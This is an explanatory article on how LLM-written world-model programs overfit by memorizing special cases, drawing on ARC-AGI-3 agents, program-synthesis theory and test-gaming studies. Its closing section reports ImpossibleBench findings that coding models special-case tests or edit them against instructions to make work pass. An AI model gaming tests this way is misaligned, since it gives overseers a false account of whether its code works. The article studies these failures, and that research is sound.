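# Overfitting in synthesized world-model code: memorized special cases in place of general rules

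## Programs as world models, and how they are checked

A world model predicts what an environment will do after an action. For example, given a chess position and a move, it returns the next position. An agent can test plans in the model and carry out only those that work there. Most world models are neural networks, which compute predictions from trained weights. Since about 2024, several research groups have instead had a language model write the world model as an ordinary computer program, based on a record of what happened when an agent acted. Such a program overfits when it reproduces the record but predicts wrongly in other situations, for example because it lists what happened in particular states instead of stating the general rule.

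The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts world models for language agents by where the prediction takes place. In one family, the language model predicts each next state itself. In the other, the language model only writes the code, and the world model is that code together with whatever runs it.

Written as code, a world model is a function with the signature `next_state = f(state, action)`. Here is one for a game in which a player walks around a grid and walls block the way:

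```python
def next_state(state, action):
    dx, dy = {"left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0), "up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1)}[action]
    x, y = state["player"]
    target = (x + dx, y + dy)
    return state if target in state["walls"] else {**state, "player": target}
```

The function doesn't refer to any particular cell, so it also works for wall layouts that nobody has recorded. Code that computes the next state is called dynamics code. A full program usually has other parts, such as a reward function, a test for whether the agent has reached the goal, and a planner. The synthesizer is the language model that writes the dynamics code, together with the search or repair procedure around it.

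Programs are appealing as world models partly because they are cheap to use. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) reports that writing the model for a box-pushing puzzle took about 400,000 tokens, or roughly $15. After that, the agent could act indefinitely without calling the language model, whereas agents that reason in words incur the cost of a call at every step. Tang, Key and Ellis also argue that people can audit knowledge held as code.

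### From recorded steps to a plan

An agent first collects data by acting, often at random in the beginning, and storing each step as a transition (a state, the action taken and the state that followed). WorldCoder, built by Tang and colleagues, gathers at least ten actions by default before it writes any code, and keeps adding transitions as it plays. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) collected all their transitions in advance, without trying to cover as much of the state space as possible. For most of their environments, they used ten runs, five equivalent to random play and five of better but still mediocre play.

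The synthesizer then receives some of these transitions in its prompt, in some systems along with a description of the environment in words, and writes a program. Next comes the replay check, which runs the code on every recorded state and action and compares each prediction with the recorded outcome. Tang and colleagues write the requirement as a logical constraint: for every transition (s, a, s′) in the record D, f(s, a) must equal s′, and the predicted reward and end-of-episode signal must match too. Dainese and colleagues likewise count a program as correct if it reproduces every transition in D. For programs that fall short they compute a score, the average over D of

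⅓·[next state correct] + ⅓·[reward correct] + ⅓·[end-of-episode signal correct],

where each bracket is 1 or 0. On this score a program can reach two thirds while getting every next state wrong, so a partial score reveals little about the dynamics code. A full score does mean that every recorded next state came out right.

A recorded transition that the code predicts wrongly is a counterexample, and it goes back to the synthesizer for repair. Dainese and colleagues' method sends one counterexample at a time. The language model receives the whole program, the state and action, the true next state and the program's wrong prediction, and is asked to explain the failure before attempting a fix. WorldCoder's prompt likewise pairs the faulty program with transitions it gets wrong. Checking and repair alternate until no counterexample remains or the budget runs out.

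The agent can now plan with a search procedure that calls the function repeatedly to predict where different action sequences lead. The agent then carries out the best sequence found. Those real actions produce new transitions, and if any contradicts the code, repair starts again.

### Three early systems

WorldCoder put this loop inside an agent that learns while it acts. It also added a second constraint, called optimism. The program must fit the record and also imply that some sequence of actions earns a reward, which gives the agent something to try.

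Dainese and colleagues treated writing the program as a search problem. Their method, GIF-MCTS (Generate, Improve and Fix with Monte Carlo Tree Search), builds a tree of candidate programs and makes more attempts on branches that do well on the recorded data. They also published a benchmark of 18 environments, ranging from classic control problems to simulated robots.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) moved to board and card games. For games with hidden information, the language model also wrote functions that estimate what a player cannot see. Planning with the generated code matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which picked its moves directly, in nine of ten games. The researchers invented four of the ten games for the study.

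The synthesizers in these studies had different amounts of help. Dainese and colleagues assume a description detailed enough to infer the logic of the environment, and Lehrach and colleagues supply the rules of the game in words. WorldCoder got only a goal in natural language, but the WorldCoder paper says the system "almost surely" learned Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, so quickly because the underlying language model had been trained on material about the game. Each of these kinds of help carries information about states that the agent never visited. Without them, a synthesizer has to infer the rules almost entirely from the recorded transitions.

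### ARC-AGI-3 and the agents of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 deliberately removes most of that help. Chollet (2026) introduced it as a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions and avoid language and outside knowledge. The agent sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), combines the levels an agent completes with the number of actions it needs relative to people playing the game for the first time. An agent scores 100% if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. According to The Decoder, the metric squares efficiency, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit for a level. The original baseline was the second-best human player. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, revised it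 because an unlucky early choice on at least one level could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*).

Frontier models scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. By November, ARC Prize's results table showed 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and stores what it keeps between moves. GPT-6.2 scored 100% with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

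These results come from models playing the games, not from tests of dynamics code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model turning unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, with logical rules and its own shorthand for tracking state. But the two harnesses carry notes or reasoning between moves, and neither requires a program that passes a replay check.

Other agents do keep such a program while they play. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) gives the clearest account. The agent starts each game with near-empty Python files for the dynamics, for reading and drawing the state, and for planning, and fills them in as it plays. One helper program performs the replay check. Another checks that the planner can find a winning route, inside the model, through levels the agent has already solved. A third carries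 out plans in the real game and compares the predicted screen with the actual one after each move. At the first difference, it stops and saves the mismatch for inspection. The agent is prompted to treat any mismatch as an error that it must fix before continuing, but it can bypass this helper by accessing the game directly. The system completely solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, averaging 58.12% RHAE, and 8 with GPT-5.4, averaging 41.29%.

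Scores on the public games rose quickly after that. The table below draws on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* and, for the Schema system, on *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues).

| Agent | What it builds and how it tests it | RHAE, public games | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | Can hand a builder the job of writing an executable world model, which has to survive attempts to falsify it | 100.0% | July |
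| Retrodict | Logs every frame; a proposed rule must reproduce the recorded history before the agent spends real actions | 99.9% | July |
| baseline1 (Rodionov) | Python world model with replay check and planner | 99.0% | July |
| Schema | Writes each game's mechanism as a program, tests it against the history and plans inside it | 98.98% | July |
| OPINE-World | One agent acts while a second rewrites the game engine and tries to break it | 78.4% | July |
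| DreamTeam | Six agent roles share and revise one executable world model | 38.1% | May |

The Schema figure includes reruns. Games that scored below 80 with Claude Opus 4.8 were run again with Claude Fable 5, and the higher score counted.

Some strong agents do not keep one complete program. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the offline Kaggle competition that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The entry's agents test guesses about a game with short batches of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files.

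RHAE counts levels and actions, so a high score is good evidence that an agent's model, if it has one, was accurate enough along the routes the agent took. The score does not account for wrong predictions in states the agent never enters, or for how the code produces correct predictions. One would have to read the code to find out whether it contains the game's rules.

### What a passed check establishes

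Dynamics code f overfits when it agrees with the environment's true transition function f* on the recorded transitions but not on all the other states and actions that can occur. In statistics, overfitting often means fitting the noise in a sample, but the environments here are mostly deterministic and so have no noise to fit. Memorized special cases cause some of these errors, but a general rule can also be wrong, as when the code lets the player walk through a kind of obstacle that never appeared in the record.

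The replay check establishes that the code is consistent with a finite record. It establishes nothing about states outside that record.

Many wrong programs can pass the replay check. Suppose the grid game is reduced to a corridor of ten cells with two actions, left and right, and the record covers six of the 20 pairs of state and action. The record doesn't constrain the other 14 pairs, each of which could lead to any of the ten cells, so 10^14 different transition functions pass the check, and only one is correct. The functions that pass include a lookup table that stores the six recorded outcomes and returns the state unchanged for everything else. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the record is a few hundred or a few thousand steps, while there are 16^4096 possible screens. Most of those screens can never arise in play, but the ones that can usually far outnumber the ones an agent has seen.

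Tang et al. and Rodionov both point out that several world models will fit when data are few, and each adds a way of choosing among them. Rodionov prompts the agent to simplify its code. WorldCoder, the system from Tang et al., has an optimism constraint that favours a program in which the agent can reach a reward. This is a sensible way to decide what to try next, but it gives no reason to think the program is right about unvisited states. Tang et al. expect some of the programs this constraint favours to prove too optimistic.

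They also prove a bound that depends on which programs are allowed. An agent that plans optimally with a program satisfying both constraints reaches its goal within L × (K + 1) actions, provided the true rules are among the allowed programs. L is the largest shortest-path distance between any two states. K is the size of the largest set of transitions such that, for each one, some allowed program gets it wrong and all the others right. K cannot exceed the number of allowed programs, so allowing only a short list of general rules keeps it small. But Python allows lookup tables, and a table can be wrong about any one entry and right about the rest, so K is at least the number of state–action pairs. For the corridor, that makes the bound at least 9 × 21 = 189 actions, far more than a player needs to walk from one end to the other. The bound covers only reaching the goal, and the program may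 still be wrong when the agent gets there.

In practice, a synthesizer does not pick at random from all the programs that fit the data. WorldCoder wrote its Sokoban model from the first 50 actions, and the same code also solved levels with more boxes, which a lookup table could not have done. The language model's prior knowledge and the later test on new levels account for this result, since the replay check would have accepted a lookup table too.

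A repair can also pass the check by memorizing a special case. Suppose that in one recorded step the player stood at (4, 7), pressed right against a red block and did not move. The five-line function above predicts (5, 7), so this transition goes back to the synthesizer as a counterexample. One repair adds red blocks to the things that stop the player. Another adds a line that makes pressing right at (4, 7) do nothing. Both repairs pass if the record contains no other encounter with a red block and no step in which the player moved right from that cell.

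## What special-casing looks like and how it builds up

The branch for cell (4, 7) adds one line to the program and does little damage on its own. But if each later counterexample gets a branch too, the program slowly turns into a list of special cases for particular locations. The example below is short enough to trace this change line by line.

### Three programs for one grid

A player moves on a 10 by 10 grid. Columns and rows run from 0 to 9, with (0, 0) at the top left. There are four actions, so the level has 100 × 4 = 400 pairs of state and action. The border blocks 40 moves, ten on each side. Ten interior walls block another 20, because each lies between two neighbouring cells and stops the player from both directions. In the other 340 pairs, the player moves one cell.

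The state includes a wall map, `state["walls"]`, which contains the two cells on either side of every wall. For a border wall, one of the two is an imaginary cell just off the grid.

Suppose the player starts at (2, 4) and presses right three times. The first two presses lead to (4, 4), and the third does nothing because of a wall. A lookup table can reproduce this record:

```python
SEEN = {((2, 4), "right"): (3, 4),
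        ((3, 4), "right"): (4, 4),
        ((4, 4), "right"): (4, 4)}

def next_state(state, action):
    cell = state["player"]
    return {**state, "player": SEEN.get((cell, action), cell)}
```

So can a movement rule with a list of exceptions, called the patch list from here on:

```python
MOVES = {"left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0), "up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1)}

def next_state(state, action):
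    x, y = state["player"]
    if (x, y) == (4, 4) and action == "right": return state
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    return {**state, "player": (x + dx, y + dy)}
```

And so can a movement rule with a wall test, the wall rule:

```python
def next_state(state, action):
    x, y = state["player"]
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    target = (x + dx, y + dy)
    if frozenset([(x, y), target]) in state["walls"]: return state
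    return {**state, "player": target}
```

All three pass the replay check. As the record grows, the lookup table needs an entry for every new step and the patch list needs a branch for every new bump into a wall, while the wall rule stays the same length.

### Five rounds of repair

Suppose the player takes 13 more steps, for a total of 16, and the synthesizer adds one branch to the patch list after each wrong prediction. Five of the 16 steps end against a wall.

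| Round | New steps | Counterexample | What stopped the player | Condition of the new branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | right at (4, 4) | interior wall | `(x, y) == (4, 4) and action == "right"` |
| 2 | 2 | right at (4, 5) | another interior wall | `(x, y) == (4, 5) and action == "right"` |
| 3 | 4 | left at (5, 5) | the wall from round 2, from the other side | `(x, y) == (5, 5) and action == "left"` |
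| 4 | 5 | right at (9, 5) | border | `(x, y) == (9, 5) and action == "right"` |
| 5 | 2 | right at (9, 4) | border, one row higher | `(x, y) == (9, 4) and action == "right"` |

In round 3 the player runs into a wall that already has a branch, but that branch applies only at (4, 5), so it doesn't help at (5, 5). The same happens at the border in round 5. The program passes replay again after each round, but after the fifth it still sends the player through a wall in 55 of the 60 blocked cases.

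If the player eventually tries all 60 blocked moves, the patch list will have 60 branches and predict all 400 pairs correctly, still without referring to `state["walls"]`. On the next level, where the walls stand elsewhere, the player can walk right from (4, 4), but the program predicts no movement. The synthesizer can't just delete the branch, because the old level is still in the record. It could replace the branch with a wall test, but narrowing the condition to `state["level"] == 1 and (x, y) == (4, 4) and action == "right"` would pass replay just as well.

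Replay does catch repairs that are too broad. *Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case for DreamTeam, a six-role agent. The model predicts that LEFT moves the player one cell, but a wall blocks the move, so the role in charge of the dynamics changes the movement rule. The changed rule then fails on an earlier step in which LEFT did move the player, which points towards a wall-collision rule. A branch for a single cell would not have failed on that earlier step. Another role, the Critic, can flag a patch as overfitting if it fixes the latest failure but breaks earlier steps. That criterion would not flag any of the five branches in the table.

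### The forms it takes

Coordinates are the simplest way to pick out a remembered state, but there are others:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Coordinate literal | `if (x, y) == (4, 4) and action == "right": return state` |
| Step count or episode | `if state["step"] == 37: door_open = True` |
| Level index | `if state["level"] == 2: walls = LEVEL_2_WALLS` |
| Saved frame or trajectory | `if (frame_hash, action) in SAVED: return SAVED[frame_hash, action]` |
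| Patch to the rendered output | `if state["step"] == 12: frame[63][40] = 11` |

Tables and constants can also express general rules, so a search for them would turn up a lot of code that isn't special-cased. For example, DreamTeam keeps a dictionary called `LEARNED_EFFECTS`, which lists how each action shifts, rotates or hides each kind of object. Its keys are actions and kinds of object, so an entry applies wherever the object is.

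A condition on the step count can also be either a general rule or a memorized case. A game with a timer needs a counter, and `step % 5 == 0` may well be the true rule for a door that opens every fifth turn, but `step == 37` usually marks when something happened in one run. The code published with *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) includes a program that relies on a counter. Twin is an ARC-AGI-3 agent that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its harness blocks every scored move until the agent's program reproduces the whole record. Its program for the game sp80 counts how many times it has been called, and its predictions depend on that count. The researchers therefore set the counter to the value it would have in an ordered replay before they tested the program on actions the agent had never tried. The program predicted the exact next frame in 93.9% of those tests, so the counter probably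 tracks something real in the game.

A branch on the level index is easy to write when the code receives the index as input. In the agent described in *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), the function that sets up a level receives both its first frame and its number. In the game tr87, which is about translating strings of symbols, level 4 requires two translations in a row and level 5 lets the player edit the translation rules. Tycho's final code used the grid, not the level number, to determine which layout applied. Level 6 then combined the two mechanics, and the agent solved it in 24 actions, compared with a human baseline of 146. A program with separate branches for levels 4 and 5 would have had no branch that handled both mechanics together.

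Sometimes a number does apply to only one level. In tu93, a 64-cell bar on the screen shows how much of a hidden move budget remains, rounded to whole cells. After one move the bar drops from 64 to 63, which is compatible with any budget from 43 to 127. The next reading, 61, narrows the range to between 43 and 51. Until there are more readings, a programmer may have no better option than a constant for that level.

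The clearest example of saved frames comes from Twin's program for bp35. The game's screen shows about 11 rows of a 28-row map and scrolls with the player, so no rule can predict what will scroll into view. The agent uses a move to look, then pastes the new strip of map into the code under a hash (a short fingerprint) of the frame from which it saw the strip. Skoutnev and colleagues deleted all 56 strips that the program contained by the end of the run, then replayed the record. The program failed on 54 of the 407 distinct transitions and got the other 353 right from its rules alone. Without the strips, it always predicted empty sky above the visible area.

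A hidden map is a set of facts, so the program has to store it somewhere. The strips are special cases because the program can look one up only when exactly the same frame comes back, whereas a map indexed by position would work from any viewpoint.

Goal tests lie outside the dynamics code, but a synthesizer can overfit them in the same way. In ft09, a puzzle about recolouring tiles, Twin's first goal test in effect stored a picture of one finished board. When the next level appeared, the test accepted its unsolved board. The agent then rewrote the test as a set of constraints on the tiles.

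Agents patch the rendered output because many of them check predictions as images, cell by cell, so one wrong pixel in a counter fails the whole frame. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), a follow-up to Rodionov's first ARC-AGI-3 paper, warns that exact matching may push an agent to fit incidental visual details. One of DreamTeam's starting templates has a field, `sprite_overrides`, that records how an object's appearance deviates from its stored picture at a given step. The field is useful for an object that rotates or disappears, but it can also be used to fix a mismatch without any rule for why the object changed. Tycho's drawing function can mark a cell as unknown, which lets the synthesizer leave the cell unpredicted instead of patching it. The verifier then reports what share of the frame the program predicted at all.

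### Missing rules and wrong rules

Wrong predictions can also come from missing rules. Before its first repair, the patch list contained only a movement rule and no remembered states. It was wrong about all 60 blocked moves because it had no rule for them.

A synthesizer can also generalize and get it wrong. After the first two bumps, at (4, 4) and (4, 5), it might conclude that nobody can move right out of column 4:

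```python
if x == 4 and action == "right": return state
```

This line reproduces the first five steps. It also covers eight cells where the player has never pressed right, so it is a general rule, but a false one. It fails two steps later, when the player moves right from (4, 6).

An advantage of general rules is that new play has a good chance of refuting a false one, because it can fail in any state it covers. A branch for a single cell is tested only when the player returns to that cell and presses the same key, and in a deterministic game with the same walls, the branch will pass that test. The surrounding movement rule keeps failing in other cells, but each failure can be patched with another branch.

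Missing rules are common early in a game. DreamTeam's model of tu93 at first had no rule for deadly contact, and it predicted that an obstacle would only block the player. When the player moved into the obstacle, the game ended, and the agent added the obstacle as a new kind of object with a rule that touching it from the side kills the player. Twin's program for ka59 leaves rules out on purpose. According to a comment in the code, the program treats each action as having no effect until the agent has seen an effect.

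One of two good examples of a wrong general rule in Tycho's runs comes from level 8 of tu93. The model had fit everything so far, and it predicted that the player could safely enter the cell of an orange patrol because the patrol would move away. The move was safe, but only because contact at a right angle destroys the patrol. After the agent corrected the rule, the model reproduced all 168 transitions that the verifier graded.

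In ka59, the model had a rule that all pistons extend downward. On level 6, the agent searched all 6,888 states it could reach under this rule and found no way to win. It revised the rule because of this failed search, not because it had seen a counterexample. The pistons' positions suggested that they extend away from the surface that holds them. The first move of the new plan confirmed the direction, and the twelfth confirmed that a piston could carry a piece upward through a barrier. The agent finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

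### How often it happens

Very little work directly counts the memorized material in world-model programs. The closest figure is the 54 transitions that depended on saved strips in bp35, which come from one run of one game.

Skoutnev and colleagues also measured something broader. They took states that the agent had visited, tried actions that it had never taken there, and compared each program's prediction with the real game. Across 25 games, the programs reproduced 99.4% of recorded transitions but only 70.1% of the 20,790 new ones. Some of that gap must come from missing and wrong rules, and the individual games show how hard it is to separate the causes:

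| Game | Recorded transitions reproduced | New transitions predicted exactly | What is known about the code or its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| wa30 | 712 of 713 | 9.9% | Errors spread over the whole playfield |
| cd82 | 87 of 87 | 56.7% | 11 cells of a progress bar account for 90% of the error |
| ft09 | 74 of 74 | 88.9% | Conditions test colours, tile sizes and spacing |
| bp35 | 506 of 506 | 92.5% | 56 saved strips of map |
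| sp80 | 1,001 of 1,001 | 93.9% | A counter of calls |

The result for wa30 looks like memorization, and Skoutnev and colleagues describe it that way. But their paper doesn't include any of that program's code, and a wrong rule for something that moves every turn could produce a similar figure. The frames were also less wrong than 9.9% suggests, with an average of about 34 of 4,096 cells incorrect. In cd82, the model handled the playfield well and mostly got the progress bar wrong. The program for bp35 has the best-documented memorized content, yet it did better on new transitions than the 305-line program for ft09, which has no stored frames and mentions level numbers only in comments. A program's error rate on new transitions is therefore a poor estimate of how much of it consists of special cases.

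Play scores are even worse for this purpose. Twin finished all nine levels of wa30 with a score of 100, using 724 actions against a human baseline of 1,843, even though its final program failed on nine out of ten new transitions. The agent checks every move against its prediction and stops at the first mismatch, so a wrong prediction typically wastes only one action.

In Lehmann and colleagues' first comparison, with Claude Opus 4.8, the version of Tycho with more accurate models scored lower. This version repaired its model automatically whenever verification failed, and its final models reproduced every graded transition on 154 of 162 completed levels. In the other version, the playing agent decided when to call for repairs. That version's final models reproduced every graded transition on 62 of 155 completed levels, but it scored 88.49 against 83.07. Each version played the games once.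 Lehmann and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to how the agents identified goals and used their models. They don't report how many of the automatic repairs were special cases.

Rodionov suggests that early commitment to an "incorrect or overly specific world model" might be one reason for his first agent's uneven results. In wa30, for example, the agent scored 49.77% with GPT-5.4 but only 9.11% with the generally stronger GPT-5.5. He doesn't count how often such commitment occurred. His prompts tell the agent to replace special cases with shared rules and to remove ad hoc rendering overrides, which suggests that he expected both to appear. He has released the files from these runs, so others could check his explanation.

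The largest study of how agents misunderstand these games, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), examines reasoning rather than code. Staff collected 160 replays with reasoning traces from the two models, wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the traces with it, and then checked the findings by hand. They had to use a special test mode for GPT-5.5 because the standard one did not return its reasoning.

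The most common failure was noticing a local effect without working out the rule behind it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one action rotated a container and saw by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions to reproduce the target picture. In other runs, models mistook an unfamiliar game for a known one such as Tetris or Breakout.

Solving a level without learning the game was the failure closest to passing replay with bad code. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character, because that belief was good enough for the level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing pieces, but the model settled on clicking each target to fill it and never recovered. In ar25, it correctly identified the mirrored movement on level 1 and discovered a new mechanic, the movable mirror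 axis, on level 2, but then made up rules about punching holes.

ARC Prize doesn't say how many of the 160 runs showed each failure. The runs involved no world-model program and no replay check, so they can't show how often special cases end up in code. The ka59 error was a wrong general rule about clicks, which the model applied to every target it saw. In an update to the Tycho study with four newer models, agents completed 1,196 of 1,200 plays of the public games, including nearly all of those in which they had no executable model to maintain. Failing to carry what they learned from one level to the next no longer stops agents from finishing these games, but the completion figures don't show whether the programs they write now contain fewer special cases.

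## Why the synthesizer writes exceptions instead of rules

Nobody has counted special cases across many world-model programs, but there are good reasons to expect them. These reasons involve how synthesizers repair code, how much freedom Python gives them, how developers train language models, and how little data an agent collects. Some of these explanations are better supported than others, because only part of the evidence comes from world models.

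### One failure at a time

A repair prompt usually describes a single failure. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues turn every recorded transition into unit tests. A repair prompt contains the current program, some instructions and the error report from one failed test. The report identifies the state that went wrong, but the language model has to infer which other states have the same problem.

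Suppose the program reproduces 99 of 100 recorded transitions. Adding a branch for the exact state and action of the failing transition brings the total to 100. The branch can't make any correct prediction wrong, because in a deterministic environment the same action in the same state always has the same result. Changing the movement rule is riskier. If 60 of the 99 correct predictions depend on that rule, the new version has to fix the failure and still get all 60 right.

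A general rule is a riskier edit than a special case, and it doesn't score any higher on the replay check when both reach the maximum of 100. It does better only when several failures share a cause. If the code mispredicts five bumps into walls, one wall test fixes all five, while a special-case branch fixes one. But an agent that stops at the first mismatch usually has only one new failure to explain.

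The search procedures around the language model also favour special-case branches. Dainese and colleagues rate each candidate program by its share of correct predictions, and Tang and colleagues choose which program to refine next partly by how many of the recorded transitions it reproduces. Adding a branch raises these scores immediately. An intermediate rewrite towards a better rule lowers them if it gets ten previously correct predictions wrong, so the search is less likely to continue from it.

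Tang and colleagues see this piecemeal growth as a strength. They argue that a world model may have to cover many kinds of objects and interactions but rarely needs an intricate algorithm, so the language model can "incrementally grow the program driven by each failed test case". This works well when each failure reveals something new, such as what a key does to a door. But when the program fails on a fifth collision with a wall, the language model can easily add a fifth special case instead of writing one rule for all walls.

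Attempts to fit new data can also damage code that already works. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, took a chess-like game from Lehrach and colleagues' study and added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces after 100 moves. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini received the rules without the tiebreak, plus transitions that demonstrated it. In one condition, these included 120 constructed positions that could not arise in play. GPT-5.4's program ended up with an accuracy of 0.4% because the model, in trying to fit these positions, had damaged parts of the game it had already got right. GPT-5.4 mini's program reached 91.6%. These are single runs on artificial data, but they show how much working code a repair can break when it changes more than the failing case.

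*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) changes the repair step in ways that should discourage special cases. After a wrong prediction, the agent stops its current plan and briefly collects related counterexamples, so the synthesizer can repair the code from a batch. The agent also groups past transitions by type of object, action and context. If a group contains different outcomes in a deterministic game, the model must be missing a distinction. For example, if pressing right sometimes moves the player and sometimes doesn't, the system looks for a property that separates the two sets of cases. A condition on that property would apply in any cell. Without this tracking, the agent's RHAE fell by 20.24 points, but the tracking also guides exploration, so the drop doesn't measure how much it improved the code.

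The other system, *CASSANDRA* (2026), generates several edits for each error and ranks them by how much they reduce the error on the current transition. It accepts an edit only if predictions also improve on a second set of transitions. A branch that handles one memorized state would normally not change any predictions on the second set, so CASSANDRA would reject it.

### What a richer language allows

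A synthesizer can write a special case only if its programming language can express one. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied how the choice of language affects overfitting in syntax-guided synthesis, where a tool receives a logical specification and a grammar that defines the allowed expressions. In each round, a learner proposes an expression that fits all the examples so far, and an oracle either proves it correct or returns a counterexample, which is added to the examples for the next round.

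The researchers ran five tools on 180 problems with six grammars and a limit of 30 minutes per run. Each problem was to find a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats and helps to prove a program correct. The smallest grammar allowed only equations between variables and constants, and each larger one added something, such as inequalities, addition or multiplication. The larger grammars made some problems solvable, but every tool also failed on problems it had solved with a smaller grammar. For the solver CVC4, allowing multiplication by constants led to 21 such failures.

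A larger grammar also makes the search longer, which could cause failures without any overfitting. To separate the two effects, Padhi and colleagues counted how many rounds one tool, LoopInvGen, needed. If a longer search were the only problem, each round would take more time but the number of rounds would stay the same. The number of rounds did stay the same in 67% of the cases where the richer grammar slowed the tool down. In another 27%, the tool also needed more rounds, which points to overfitting because more of its proposals fit the examples but failed elsewhere.

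One benchmark, `fib_19`, shows the effect clearly:

| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | Equations | Not solved | – |
| Intervals | Inequalities | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Octagons | Addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra | Multiplication by constants | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | Multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano | Arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

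In round 16 with the Peano grammar, LoopInvGen generated a condition that included the clauses 2y = n and y(m − 1) = m. These happened to fit the examples but had no evident connection to what the loop does. The tool reached the same invariant as with Polyhedra, 31 rounds later.

Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting as the number of expressions in the grammar that fit the examples but violate the specification. Adding expressions to a grammar never reduces this number. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. In its extreme form, if a grammar can express every function from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs, every learner has some problem it can't solve without an example for every input.

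The ten-cell corridor from earlier has 20 inputs, one for each pair of cell and action. If we count functions rather than program texts, the potential for overfitting after six recorded steps is 10^14 − 1. Suppose instead that a program can only choose, for each action, whether to move the player by −1, 0 or 1 cells, stopping at the ends of the corridor. This language contains only nine functions. One step left and one step right in the middle of the corridor rule out eight of them, so the potential for overfitting drops to zero.

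Unrestricted Python is at the other extreme, because it can express all 10^20 functions for the corridor. Tang and colleagues chose it because they consider a fully general language important for a general-purpose learner. Rodionov also lets the agent write any Python, without a specialized language for games. The theorem shows that the examples alone can't prevent a learner from picking a bad program, but it doesn't show how often that will happen.

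World-model synthesizers also lack the oracle that the tools in these experiments had. LoopInvGen spent time on wrong expressions but never returned one, because the oracle rejected them all. A world-model synthesizer can check a program only against the record, so a wrong program that fits the record stays in use until the agent happens to act in a state that exposes the error.

Padhi and colleagues' remedy is to try smaller grammars as well. Their first version, PLearn, runs copies of a synthesis tool in parallel with different grammars and takes the first solution. With PLearn, the number of failures tended to fall as the largest grammar grew. The second, hybrid enumeration, searches the grammars in a single process, roughly in order of how many expressions each step would add. LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration was on average five times as fast as the winner of the relevant track of a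 2018 competition, and it solved two problems that no entrant had solved.

A world-model synthesizer could do something similar by first writing rules over types of objects and turning to general Python only if those rules fail. But nobody knows in advance which vocabulary an unfamiliar game requires. The Equalities grammar left little room for overfitting on `fib_19`, but it couldn't express the answer. A preference for short programs is less rigid. The section on description length gives a bound that links program length to error.

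### Training on tests

Developers train many coding models with rewards for passing tests, which could plausibly teach the models to write code that recognizes the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models do this, but not whether training is the cause. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, then told the models to follow the specification. Any program that passed therefore violated the specification.

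The study tested eight models, all from 2025, so the rates are not a guide to current systems. For the main results, the researchers used a strict prompt to discourage cheating. The highest rate was 76%, for GPT-5 on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, when the researchers had changed one expected value. On similarly altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short self-contained problems, GPT-5's rate was 2.9%.

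The models also cheated in different ways. On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing, writing code that checked for the exact test and returned the expected answer. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, despite instructions not to. World-model synthesizers aren't meant to edit the record, but blocking edits doesn't prevent special-casing, as Zhong and colleagues found when they made the tests read-only.

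Working conditions made a large difference:

| Change | Effect on the cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failures | Rose from 33% to 38%, averaged over all models |
| Replacing a loose prompt with a strict one that tells the model to stop and report flawed tests | Fell from 92% to 1% for GPT-5, and from over 85% to 33% for o3 |
| Letting the model give up and flag the task for a human | Fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1 |

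Many world-model harnesses resemble the conditions in which cheating was more common. They require the code to reproduce every observation, and when it fails, they report the failure and ask for another attempt. They often give the synthesizer no way to mark an observation as unexplained. Tycho is an exception, since its code can mark a cell of the screen as unknown.

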